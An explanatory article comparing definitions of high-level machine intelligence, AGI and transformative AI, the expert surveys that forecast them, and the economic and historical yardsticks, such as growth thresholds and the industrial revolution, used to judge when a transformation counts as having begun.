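# High-Level Machine Intelligence and Transformative AI: Definitions, the Link Between Them, and Forecasting

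## What the two terms mean

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) are two terms for advanced AI. Researchers define HLMI by what machines can do, usually compared with human workers, and TAI by its effect on the world, usually compared with the agricultural or industrial revolution. Both terms come up mostly in forecasting. Several groups have surveyed AI researchers about when they expect HLMI, and others have taken the answers as a guide to when AI might transform society. Using the surveys this way assumes a link between HLMI and TAI, and the link required depends on how each term is defined.

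"A program that translates novels as well as a professional translator" is a capability definition. A panel of judges could settle whether a program meets it by reading its translations. "A program that puts most professional translators out of work" is an impact definition. Reading the translations would not be enough to settle whether a program meets it, because the outcome also depends on publishers, prices, copyright law and what readers will buy. Publishers might keep hiring translators even if the program were excellent, or replace most of them with a mediocre program because it was cheap.

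LawAI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions across 69 terms, separates terms about the form of a system from terms about its effects on society, and bases the choice between them on what the term will be used for. Scientists who want to build a system need a description of it, while people who want to study or regulate AI usually do better with definitions that start from its impacts or from particular capabilities.

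Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the most familiar term, is looser than either HLMI or TAI. Its many definitions agree only roughly that it means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2026 that this looseness did little harm while every version of AGI was far away, because a rough idea was enough. It does harm now because AI abilities are so uneven that systems have met some people's definitions while falling well short of others'. The same reasoning applies to HLMI and TAI. A forecaster looking forty years ahead could reasonably treat them as one event, but when they are nearer, the number of years between them may be what a government or company most needs to know.

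### High-level machine intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined the term HLMI for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked respondents to take HLMI to mean a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field.

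Müller and Bostrom thought "human-level intelligence" was hard to define and likely to put some respondents off. "Artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" were already associated with particular groups and opinions, and the survey had to work for people who disagreed sharply about the field. Many of the philosophers they invited were sceptical of large claims about AI, while those at the AGI conferences had committed themselves to building general systems. Müller and Bostrom therefore chose a term without such associations and defined it by behaviour, so respondents did not need a view on whether machines can think. They noted that a machine meeting the definition would very likely pass the classic Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

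The definition was still unclear in places. One expert replied that they could not tell what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later regretted the word "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people have. Farming and glassblowing each count as one profession, so a machine could handle most professions and still be unable to do the work of a very large share of the world's workers.

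The name has also varied. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, Bostrom elsewhere reported the same question as one about "human-level machine intelligence", the concept the questionnaire had been worded to avoid. A later survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), uses "HLMI" for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence, and spells out the terms only when comparing them. The threshold has changed too. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked about machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much higher threshold than doing most professions as well as a typical person. A date for HLMI therefore means little unless the reader knows which wording the respondents saw.

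### Transformative AI

The term TAI comes from philanthropy. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and Holden Karnofsky (2016) explained why in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The organisation judged causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply. To assess the upper end of that scale, Karnofsky named the most significant developments in history and asked whether anything in a given field could compare. Nothing in most fields could, but he thought AI might. He set aside whether a machine has human-like consciousness or emotions, since that question had little bearing on this comparison.

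The rough definition follows directly from the question. Transformative AI is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a detailed definition, under which AI counts as transformative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- AI systems could do, without human help, everything that human scientists would have to do to develop some other technology, and people later come to credit that technology as the main driver of a transition on this scale.
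- AI systems could do, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or those that earned more than half of all wages, or both.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

For short, these are the science condition, the jobs condition and the technology condition. The jobs condition is purely a capability definition, because it concerns what machines could do and at what price. AI can be said to have met either of the other two only after a transition has happened in the world. The detailed definition of TAI is therefore a hybrid, and its jobs condition is the part closest to HLMI. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a similar condition today. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), he prefers "transformative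 AI" to "AGI" and would say that it has arrived once AI passes what he calls the Economic Turing Test for half of all "money-weighted" jobs. Weighting by money removes the ambiguity over farming and glassblowing, but it also makes a highly paid lawyer count for more than a poorly paid farmhand.

Karnofsky wrote that neither the rough definition nor the detailed one strictly implies the other, although he thought that anything meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one. Machines might be able to do the tasks behind most of the jobs of 2016 at a competitive price, but laws and habits might keep them out of most workplaces, or people might move into new kinds of work and live much as before. The jobs condition would then hold without a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Conversely, AI might make human scientists so productive that a new energy source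 or branch of medicine remade the world, even though the AI could never have done the research alone. That would fit the rough definition but might miss all three conditions of the detailed one, since the science condition requires machines to be able to work unaided. Karnofsky included that requirement to clearly distinguish systems that meet it from the AI of 2016. He did not expect laboratories to dismiss their scientists, and thought that people and machines might well make faster progress together.

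Karnofsky meant TAI to be, for the most part, a less restrictive term than HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's wording, AGI, or Bostrom's "superintelligence", an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. AI that qualified for any of those terms would probably meet the jobs condition. AI could also be transformative without qualifying for any of them, if its impact came from a few fields in which it outperformed people. One of his examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Another is AI that speeds up one very important area of science but is limited elsewhere. A third is AI that greatly expands surveillance by interpreting data that would otherwise require huge numbers of analysts, though he left open whether that change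 would be large enough to qualify.

Even the easier inference, from HLMI to the jobs condition, has two gaps. First, Müller and Bostrom's definition does not mention cost, so a machine that did most jobs well but cost ten times the human wage would be HLMI and still fail the jobs condition. Karnofsky considered this a minor discrepancy because computing has tended to get cheaper quickly. Second, the definition does not make clear what "most" measures. If it refers to the number of professions, HLMI could cover neither most jobs nor half of wages.

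Later writers have not always distinguished capability from impact. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) define TAI as algorithms that let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, and so automate all human labour "if implemented". Their next sentence quotes Karnofsky's rough definition as if it were equivalent. But their own wording is one of the most demanding capability definitions in use, stricter than Müller and Bostrom's HLMI, while Karnofsky's was meant to include systems that lack many human abilities. An economist who wants to model full automation has good reason to choose the stricter definition, but it could lead to forecasts of TAI many years later than those based on Karnofsky's.

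### How large a change

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered Open Philanthropy's definition misunderstood it and imagined something too small. He partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that sounds similar but usually refers to a far smaller change.

The phrase "fourth industrial revolution" became common in business and policy writing around the time that Karnofsky wrote, but the numbering suggests that it usually means a smaller change than the one he described. It puts the change in a series with the second and third industrial revolutions. On the measures that Muehlhauser charted, those two had much smaller effects than the first, as did the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. Klaus Schwab, the founder and executive chairman of the World Economic Forum, made a stronger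 claim in *The 4th Industrial Revolution* (2016). He wrote that the transformation would be "unlike anything humankind has experienced before" in its scale, scope and complexity, which, taken at face value, is at least as large a change as the one Karnofsky described.

Muehlhauser chose six measures that historians can estimate over long periods: life expectancy, economic output per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, the energy each person commands, the capacity to make war (as a stand-in for technological power) and the share of people who live in democracies. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, an essay on his website, gives the figures behind the charts. Before industrialisation, average life expectancy across the world may have varied by about five years. By 2000 it was about 36 years above its highest pre-industrial level. World output per person, in 1990 dollars,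 stayed between 90 and 200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. On an ordinary chart, the ups and downs of the earlier centuries look like a straight line.

The rough definition of TAI requires a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Electricity and the internal combustion engine altered daily life almost everywhere, but *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that neither alone changed the nature of civilisation as the agricultural revolution did, or moved measures of well-being as far as the industrial revolution did. AI could therefore become as useful as electricity and still not be transformative. Muehlhauser guesses that even a universal cure for cancer would matter vastly less than AI able to automate most human labour. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone found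 the definition's standard unclear as well as high, and proposed a scale with three levels of transformation instead.

Muehlhauser assumed for convenience that the industrial revolution caused the gains that followed it, and said that this was quite plausibly wrong. His data measure how much the world changed over the period, but not how much of that change any one invention caused. The definition of TAI requires AI to bring about the transition, which is harder to establish than that a transition took place.

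The other feature is speed. The rough definition doesn't specify how fast the change must come, so a transition as large as the industrial revolution but spread over a century would qualify. The industrial revolution itself was slow by the standards of current talk about AI. Historians usually date it in Britain from about 1760 to 1830, and the large gains in welfare took many more decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two prominent sceptics of rapid AI-driven change, note in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that annual growth in the period averaged below 3 per cent, and that what set it apart was how long the growth lasted. In a footnote to Muehlhauser's note, Open Philanthropy explained that by a decent chance of such an impact within a few decades, it meant that developments in AI might by then have more or less "locked in" the change, much as the eventual effects of the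 industrial revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most people had felt them.

### Feasibility, adoption and the median forecast

Feasibility means that machines could do the work, whether or not anyone uses them for it, and adoption means that people do use them. The surveys of HLMI concern feasibility, and the wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is explicit: "Think feasibility, not adoption." The rough definition of TAI also requires some adoption, because an unused machine does not set off an industrial revolution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. They write that much of the apparent disagreement among AI forecasters arises because forecasters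 are predicting different ones of these or defining AGI differently, but that plenty of disagreement remains when the definitions match.

Whether AI can feasibly do a job depends partly on what society allows. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil that a laboratory test cannot show whether a system outperforms people at their jobs, because a job depends on its surroundings. For example, whether AI can do a medical researcher's work depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do. Grace and colleagues instructed their survey respondents to ignore parts of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury. It is less clear how respondents should treat the medical researcher's work, where the obstacle is a lack of permission. Two respondents with identical views about technology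 could resolve this differently and give different years.

Most reports of these surveys quote the median forecast. Müller and Bostrom asked each person for the year by which HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and the median answer was 2040. The mean was 2081, because a few people named years in the very distant future. Both figures exclude the seven people who answered "never". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* instead reports the year in which a probability curve fitted to all the answers reaches 50 per cent, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey. Under either method, the reported year is the one by which the group thinks HLMI is as likely as not to have arrived.

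### Three claims in the word "precursor"

A precursor comes before something else and helps to bring it about. When people call HLMI a precursor to a transformation, they may be making any of three claims:

- HLMI would be enough: once machines can do nearly all human work, a transformation follows.
- HLMI is needed: no transformation will happen without it.
- HLMI would come first: whatever the causes, its date is the earlier one.

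A technology can precede a transformation and help cause it without being enough to bring it about. Steam power came before the industrial revolution and helped to drive it, but Narayanan and Kapoor remark in AI Snake Oil that if the invention of steam power were all it took, the Roman Empire would have had an industrial revolution.

Karnofsky claimed, with hedges, that HLMI would be enough for TAI. He thought HLMI would "likely" meet the jobs condition, and that anything that met one of the detailed conditions would "quite likely" fit the rough definition. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the two together would have about an 81 per cent chance. He denied that HLMI is necessary for TAI. This mattered to his forecast, which relied on there being many possible paths to TAI, some of which would not require machines to reproduce most of what human brains do.

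From these two positions something follows about timing that the word "precursor" tends to hide. If HLMI is enough for TAI but not needed for it, TAI arrives no later than HLMI and may well arrive earlier. A date for HLMI then works as a latest date for TAI. With *q* for the chance that HLMI, having arrived by a given year, counts as TAI, the relation is

P(TAI by that year) ≥ *q* × P(HLMI by that year).

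If survey respondents give HLMI a 50 per cent chance by some year and *q* is 0.8, the chance of TAI by that year is at least 40 per cent, and any chance of reaching TAI without HLMI adds to that. Karnofsky applied the same reasoning, without the algebra, to Müller and Bostrom's survey. Among the most-cited authors surveyed, the median year for a 10 per cent chance of HLMI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within twenty years of when he wrote. Because HLMI was mostly the more restrictive idea, he took the result as support for his own estimate of at least a 10 per cent chance of TAI within twenty years. He gave the survey limited weight because he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought, and he relied more on long conversations with a few AI researchers.

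The inequality holds only if "TAI" refers to a system that exists. That meaning fits the jobs condition, which machines could meet as soon as they were good enough and cheap enough. If TAI instead means that the transition is under way, the machines must first be adopted, so a transformation that depends on HLMI would start some time after HLMI arrives. The survey date that Karnofsky used as a latest estimate for TAI would then be an early estimate.

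## What different definitions demand

When Katja Grace and her colleagues first surveyed machine-learning researchers about HLMI, in 2016, they consulted all the earlier surveys of AI experts and started from Müller and Bostrom's wording, but ended up with a definition that was much harder to meet. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). They pointed out that surveys using the easier definition should, other things being equal, give earlier dates.

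Definitions of HLMI and AGI have multiplied, and they differ in more ways than their names suggest. Definitions of TAI also differ, mostly in how large the change must be, how fast it must happen, and when it counts as having begun.

### Definitions by capability

The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept the 2016 sentence and added an instruction to think about feasibility. For questions about single tasks, such as folding laundry, the survey defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could manage the task in less than a year if it chose to. The HLMI question did not include this definition, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether machines that nobody had yet built could count. A companion question about full automation of labour was clearer, because respondents had to estimate when "machines could be built" to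 do any occupation better and more cheaply than workers. The survey team expected the two milestones to be close together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, but respondents placed them many decades apart.

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues used a less demanding definition than the 2016 one. They asked new respondents about machines "collectively able to perform almost all tasks" (more than 90 per cent) of economic relevance better than the median person paid to do each task. In the same survey, they gave people who had answered in 2016 the old wording again, so that they could compare each person's two answers.

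Some modellers of AI risk define HLMI as machines that, alone or together, can do almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do, or can learn to do them quickly by human standards. They preferred "high-level machine intelligence" to "human-level", "AGI" and "transformative AI" because people often read assumptions about the nature of intelligence into those terms. Müller and Bostrom coined the term for a similar reason. Although this definition covers only information processing, it still demands very broad abilities, because managers, scientists and company founders have to deal with unpredictable people and places, and a machine would have to handle the thinking part of their jobs.

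*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the shortest definition of HLMI, which is AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task. In that source the H stands for "human-level", although AIs that met the definition would be well past the human level.

AGI has a longer history of definitions. *AGI*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, begins with a 1997 definition, from a discussion of international security, that required systems to rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". It also quotes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR itself reserves the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on projects that last for months.

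Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine definitions of AGI in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) and replaced the single threshold with a series of levels. A Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, an Exceptional AGI reaches the 99th, and a system at the top level, superintelligence, outperforms everyone. They thought many earlier definitions fitted the Competent level best, but they matched OpenAI's charter to the Exceptional level. The charter's wording hardly requires that, since it doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, or by how much.

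The most detailed recent definition is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panel of AI researchers, economists, industry figures and people with strong forecasting records about a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

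| Definition | Share of tasks | Human comparator | Cost limit | Physical work | One system or many | Able now, or able to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | "Human workers", no level given | Cheaper than people | Counts | "Machines"; not specified | Able; the 2023 text adds "think feasibility, not adoption" |
| HLMI, *Forecasting AI Progress* | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Median person paid to do the task | None | Counts, since nothing excludes it | Many, collectively | Able now |
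| HLMI, information-processing version | Almost all economically relevant information-processing tasks | People, no level given | None | Does not count | Either | Either will do |
| HLMI, AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task | "Humans", no level given | None | Does not count | "AIs"; not specified | Able now |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 | Five times human cost | Does not count | One, on sale | Able now |
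| AGI, Morris and colleagues | Most cognitive tasks, no figure given | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, or everyone, by level | None | Not required | One | Able now, and also able to learn new skills |

Definitions differ in which humans they compare a machine with. If the standard is the median person paid to do each task, the machine is compared with a tax accountant on tax returns and an anaesthetist on anaesthesia. A machine that beat the median professional at nine tasks in ten would have a wider range of skills than any human has ever had. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. This is a much easier test to pass on any one professional task, because such an adult would be worse than the accountant at tax returns and worse than the anaesthetist at anaesthesia.

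People also get better at their jobs, partly by using AI, so the human standard can rise over time. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the human in the comparison may use tools. They point out that comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be of little use to a buyer, because real drivers have them. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids a rising standard by fixing the comparison at 2025 performance. But according to a footnote to the same post, its AGI question is about the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Beating the best person alive is much harder than beating the 90th percentile, so someone who had read only the footnote could reasonably name a later year.

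A definition that requires a percentage of tasks depends on how someone divides work into tasks, since drafting a contract might count as one task or a dozen. Requiring every task avoids this problem, but a single exception could then delay the milestone for decades. Morris and colleagues do not set a percentage. They expect the right one to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people whom everyone regards as intelligent also fail at some tasks. They would treat a system as general once testers who keep inventing new tasks can find only failures too odd to matter.

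The Forecasting Research Institute has used two cost limits within a year. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critical post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes the scenarios given to the panel in 2025, in which a capability counted only if the computing cost no more than the salary of a suitable human professional. The other limit, five times human cost, brings the milestone forward to a time when most employers would still have no financial reason to switch to AI.

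None of the definitions in the table requires that there be enough copies of an AI system to replace all the workers it matches. Open Philanthropy included that condition in a report on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it. In the report, AI "could readily automate" a share of tasks only if it is good enough and there is enough computing power to run a copy in place of every person who does them. Suppose a billion people work at desks and the world's chips can run ten million copies of a system that matches them. The system might well be AGI by any of the tests above, but it could replace only 1 per cent of desk workers.

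Because Zhang and colleagues' definition counts what machines can do collectively, a large enough collection of narrow programs, such as one for reading X-rays and another for routing lorries, could meet it even if none of them could do anything outside its speciality. Morris and colleagues would call each of those programs narrow AI, however good it was. They also require a system to learn new skills, because no developer can prepare it in advance for every use. The information-processing version of HLMI also mentions learning, but as an alternative to present ability, which makes the definition easier to meet. A machine that could not yet do the work would still qualify if it could learn to do it quickly.

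### One imagined system

A single hypothetical system, on sale to anyone, does 92 per cent of all desk tasks better than nine in ten of the professionals who do them. It costs three times as much as human workers would and cannot do physical work.

The system does not meet Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI because it fails at 8 per cent of desk tasks and all physical tasks, and it costs too much. It also fails the AI Futures Project's test, but only because it fails at those desk tasks.

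Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, neither the price nor the missing 8 per cent would disqualify the system, but physical work counts. If desk tasks made up 80 per cent of all economically relevant tasks, the system would do 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74 per cent of the total. It would pass 90 per cent only if desk tasks made up nearly 98 per cent of the total. The information-processing version ignores physical work, so the system passes if 92 per cent counts as "almost all", for which Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 90 per cent. Someone with a stricter standard would want to know whether the system could quickly learn the rest.

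The system meets the price and quality requirements of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Whether it counts as AGI depends on how the 92 per cent is spread, because the system has to reach 90 per cent in every mainly non-physical occupation. It would be AGI if it did 92 per cent of the tasks in each occupation, but not if it did 96 per cent in half of them and 88 per cent in the other half, even though the average would be the same. In either case, it would exceed the 2025 scenarios' cost limit.

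Morris and colleagues would probably call a system that can do 92 per cent of desk work an Expert AGI, but only if it could learn new skills, however well it did on other tasks. The system is not AGI in METR's sense if the 8 per cent it cannot do consists of projects that take months rather than small chores. Under OpenAI's charter, it qualifies if desk work makes up more than about 54 per cent of economically valuable work, because 92 per cent of that share would be more than half of the total. Müller and Bostrom's older definition is based on professions, and a system that leaves part of every profession undone has arguably not carried out any of them.

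So the system can be AGI under two detailed definitions while failing three of the four definitions of HLMI. Neither label is consistently stricter. The effects of small changes to the system are also hard to guess from the labels. Cutting its price to a tenth of the human wage would change none of the results for the six definitions in the table. Adding robots that did 92 per cent of physical tasks equally well would make it HLMI for Zhang and colleagues and change no other result. If the system were only slightly better than the median professional, it would no longer be AGI for the Forecasting Research Institute and would drop to Competent AGI for Morris and colleagues, but the result for Zhang and colleagues would stay the same.

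At its original price, the system would fail Karnofsky's jobs condition for TAI, which requires machines to work at roughly the cost of employing people. It might pass if it cost a tenth of the human wage. Price matters more in this definition than in most definitions of HLMI or AGI, which is reasonable because the definition is meant to identify machines that could change the economy.

### Definitions by effect

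Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four existing definitions of TAI and found all of them ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what would count as radical. Another covered any AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. That definition is extremely broad, and it is based on capability even though the term "transformative" refers to impact. The two that mentioned the industrial revolution were also vague about the comparison.

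Their own proposal starts from irreversibility. A change is practically irreversible if no motivated group could undo it, even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Electricity meets this test because cutting it off now would wreck healthcare and trade and cost a great many lives. Among irreversible changes they then distinguish by breadth, meaning how many parts of life a change reaches, and by extremity, meaning how far it moves things. This gives three levels:

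- **Narrowly transformative AI** could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war.
- **Transformative AI** could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A general rise in productivity would be one sign of it.
- **Radically transformative AI** could also shift the measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent.

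Karnofsky's TAI corresponds to the third level, so "transformative AI" now has two standard meanings, change on the scale of electricity or on the scale of the industrial revolution. Someone who predicts TAI within ten years may mean either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that wider use of the AI of their day in surveillance and autonomous weapons could be enough to reach the first level. For the third, they had in mind systems that could do most economically relevant tasks or much of scientific research. They did not assume that AI would reach the levels in order. Nuclear weapons never led to a broader transformation, and AI might reach the third level without the warning of passing through the lower ones first.

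All three definitions use the word "could". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined the levels by potential because nobody can be sure beforehand how much change a system will cause. People can therefore label a system early, but they have to judge how it would change the world if it were used. The imagined office system clearly has the potential for the second level if its price falls. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether it has the potential for the third.

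Growth in world output is easier to measure. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast TAI for Open Philanthropy, told Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that TAI in the sense she used makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy has been doubling about every 25 years, and with TAI it would double every two and a half. A doubling time of *T* years corresponds to annual growth of

*g* = 2^(1/*T*) − 1,

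which gives about 2.8 per cent at present and 32 per cent after TAI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set almost the same threshold from the other direction. He defined explosive growth as growth in gross world product of more than 30 per cent a year. Gross world product, as Coefficient Giving explains on the report's current page, is the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. Other people have set the bar much lower. METR lists a definition of AGI, which it traces to Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, that requires world growth of 10 per cent, along with one that requires $100 billion in profits and has nothing to do with the size of the world economy.

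| Threshold | Growth per year | Doubling time | World output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth, as Cotra gives it | 2.8% | 25 years | 1.3 |
| AGI by growth, as METR reports it | 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| Explosive growth, Davidson | 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| TAI, Cotra in Filan | 32% | 2.5 years | 16 |

A growth threshold requires the change to be fast, which Karnofsky's rough definition does not. Suppose AI raised growth to 5 per cent a year and held it there for a century. World output would multiply about 130 times, against 16 times at the recent rate, leaving the economy eight times larger than it would otherwise have been. Many historians would readily compare that change with the industrial revolution. Yet growth would never have come near the 30 per cent required by Davidson's test, which the industrial revolution itself would also have failed by a wide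 margin.

The threshold can also miss changes that have little to do with output. If AI allowed a few governments to make themselves impossible to remove, the change might be as lasting as any in history even if growth stayed at 3 per cent. Taken literally, the threshold would also count a rapid recovery from a collapse in output. If a war cut world output by a quarter and output fully recovered in one year, growth that year would be 33 per cent. A usable growth definition would have to require the higher rate to last and to take output well above its previous peak.

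Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, proposed a scale from 1 to 10 that covers effects of every kind. TheZvi quotes it from Silver's book *On the Edge* in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. As on the earthquake scale, each level is ten times as powerful as the one below and about a tenth as common. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower. A commercially successful product that matters in its own category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper, is a 5. Post-it notes just reach 6, credit cards are a low 7, and electricity, cars and the internet are 8s. Level 9 is for the most important inventions, among them fire, the wheel, agriculture and the printing press. A 10 begins a new epoch for the planet, which would happen if AI replaced humanity as the dominant force.

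The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel which level AI will reach by 2040, so the scale now works in practice as a set of impact definitions. However, it has no unit, because no instrument measures an invention's importance the way a seismograph measures ground movement, and "ten times as powerful" is only a figure of speech. TheZvi thinks several of Silver's placings are wrong. For example, Silver put the blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, but TheZvi's readers ranked the blockchain well below several of the 6s in a poll.

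Silver's scale conflicts more seriously with Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's, because the two rank nuclear weapons and electricity in opposite orders. Silver makes nuclear weapons a 9, a level above electricity, because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity and he counts what might happen as well as what has happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone put nuclear weapons on their lowest level and electricity on the middle one, because electricity reached almost every part of life and nuclear weapons did not. Neither ranking is a mistake, but a forecast that AI will be "bigger than electricity" could be true on one scale and false on the other, so it would help if forecasters said whether they were counting risks.

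TheZvi also doubts that AI could stop at 9. He thinks AI that mattered as much as agriculture would almost certainly be able to produce something smarter than people, and would soon become a 10. If he is right, AI would reach 9 and 10 at nearly the same time, so choosing one or the other as the threshold would make little difference to a forecast. The important line would then be between 8 and 9, roughly where Karnofsky drew it.

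### When a transition counts as having begun

People who accepted the industrial revolution as the standard and agreed on all the facts about it could still give very different dates for it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone follow a chronology that places the shift from water power to large-scale use of coal between 1770 and 1800. Muehlhauser suggested in a note for Open Philanthropy that the point of no return may have come by 1810. World output per person clearly rose above its ancient range only during the nineteenth century. A forecaster who foresaw all this in 1750 might have answered "about 1785", "1810" or "the second half of the next century", depending on whether the question was about the shift to coal, the point of no return or output per person.

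Anyone can check the statistics, but they come late. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that general-purpose technologies often raise productivity noticeably only after people have made many of the early improvements to them and invented many complementary technologies. The steam engine could not do much for national income until people had built factories around it. By the time growth crosses a threshold set to identify such a transition, the decisions that shaped the transition may be decades old.

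The point of no return is far harder to find. To show that the industrial revolution was inevitable by 1810, one would have to show that no war, law or collapse of trade after that year could have stopped it. Nobody alive in 1810 could have known that, and although historians can debate it with two centuries of hindsight, Muehlhauser wrote only that the revolution "may" have been inevitable by then. The test of practical irreversibility helps somewhat once people depend on a technology, because one can estimate what they would lose by giving it up, but it helps much less at the start of a transition, when hardly anyone depends on the new machines.

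Cotra avoided this difficulty by forecasting when a transformative system would arrive instead of when the transition would happen. She defined a model as transformative if, introduced into the world as it is today, it would lead the economy to double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. She thought a virtual worker that could do whatever people do remotely, about as well, as fast and as cheaply, would be sufficient but not quite necessary. She then estimated when the computing power to train such a model would become affordable. This gives forecasters a definite target, but the definition now depends on an uncertain claim about how an economy would respond to a machine that does not exist. Cotra acknowledged that using affordability as a proxy could give a date that was too late or too early. A collection of specialised models might transform the economy before anyone could train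 a single general one, or the computing power might become affordable before the training data were available.

People who expect AI to change the world slowly have the most reason to specify which date they are forecasting. If output started doubling every two and a half years soon after the right machine appeared, the machine's arrival, the point of no return and the evidence in the statistics would all fall within a few years of each other, and the choice between them would matter little. At the pace of the nineteenth century, they would be spread over most of a hundred years. For a government that hopes to influence the outcome, the useful date is the point of no return, after which it can no longer do so. Of the three dates, this is the only one that no one can observe as it passes.

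## The view that high-level machine intelligence would bring a transformation

People who expect HLMI to lead to TAI argue in three steps that machines could push the world economy past a growth threshold used to define TAI. First, machines that can do human work would probably count as transformative under Karnofsky's detailed definition. Second, once such machines exist, a country can add workers by spending money, as it now adds equipment. Third, machines can also do research, raising productivity, which pays for more machine researchers.

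Cotra put the chance of TAI at about 50 per cent by 2050 and 80 per cent by 2100. Her colleague Davidson wrote his 2021 report because Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss figures that high. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, which Open Philanthropy also supported, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weighed three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections.

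### From HLMI to the jobs condition

HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it meets Karnofsky's jobs condition, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers can also do the work that earns half of all wages.

Müller and Bostrom's wording sets no cost limit, so the first machines to fit it might be too expensive to meet the jobs condition. That would probably delay the condition being met rather than prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computing prices halve roughly every two and a half years. If computing hardware were the whole cost of a machine, one that cost ten times the human wage would match the wage after about eight years, and one that cost a thousand times the wage would take about 25 years. Motors and steel do not get cheaper nearly as fast, so the delay could be longer for physical work.

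Karnofsky had another reason to think broad ability would be enough. A system able to do most jobs would probably be far better than people at some of them, so it might also meet his science or technology condition. This is plausible, but it is a guess about how machine abilities would vary across jobs and doesn't follow from the definition of HLMI.

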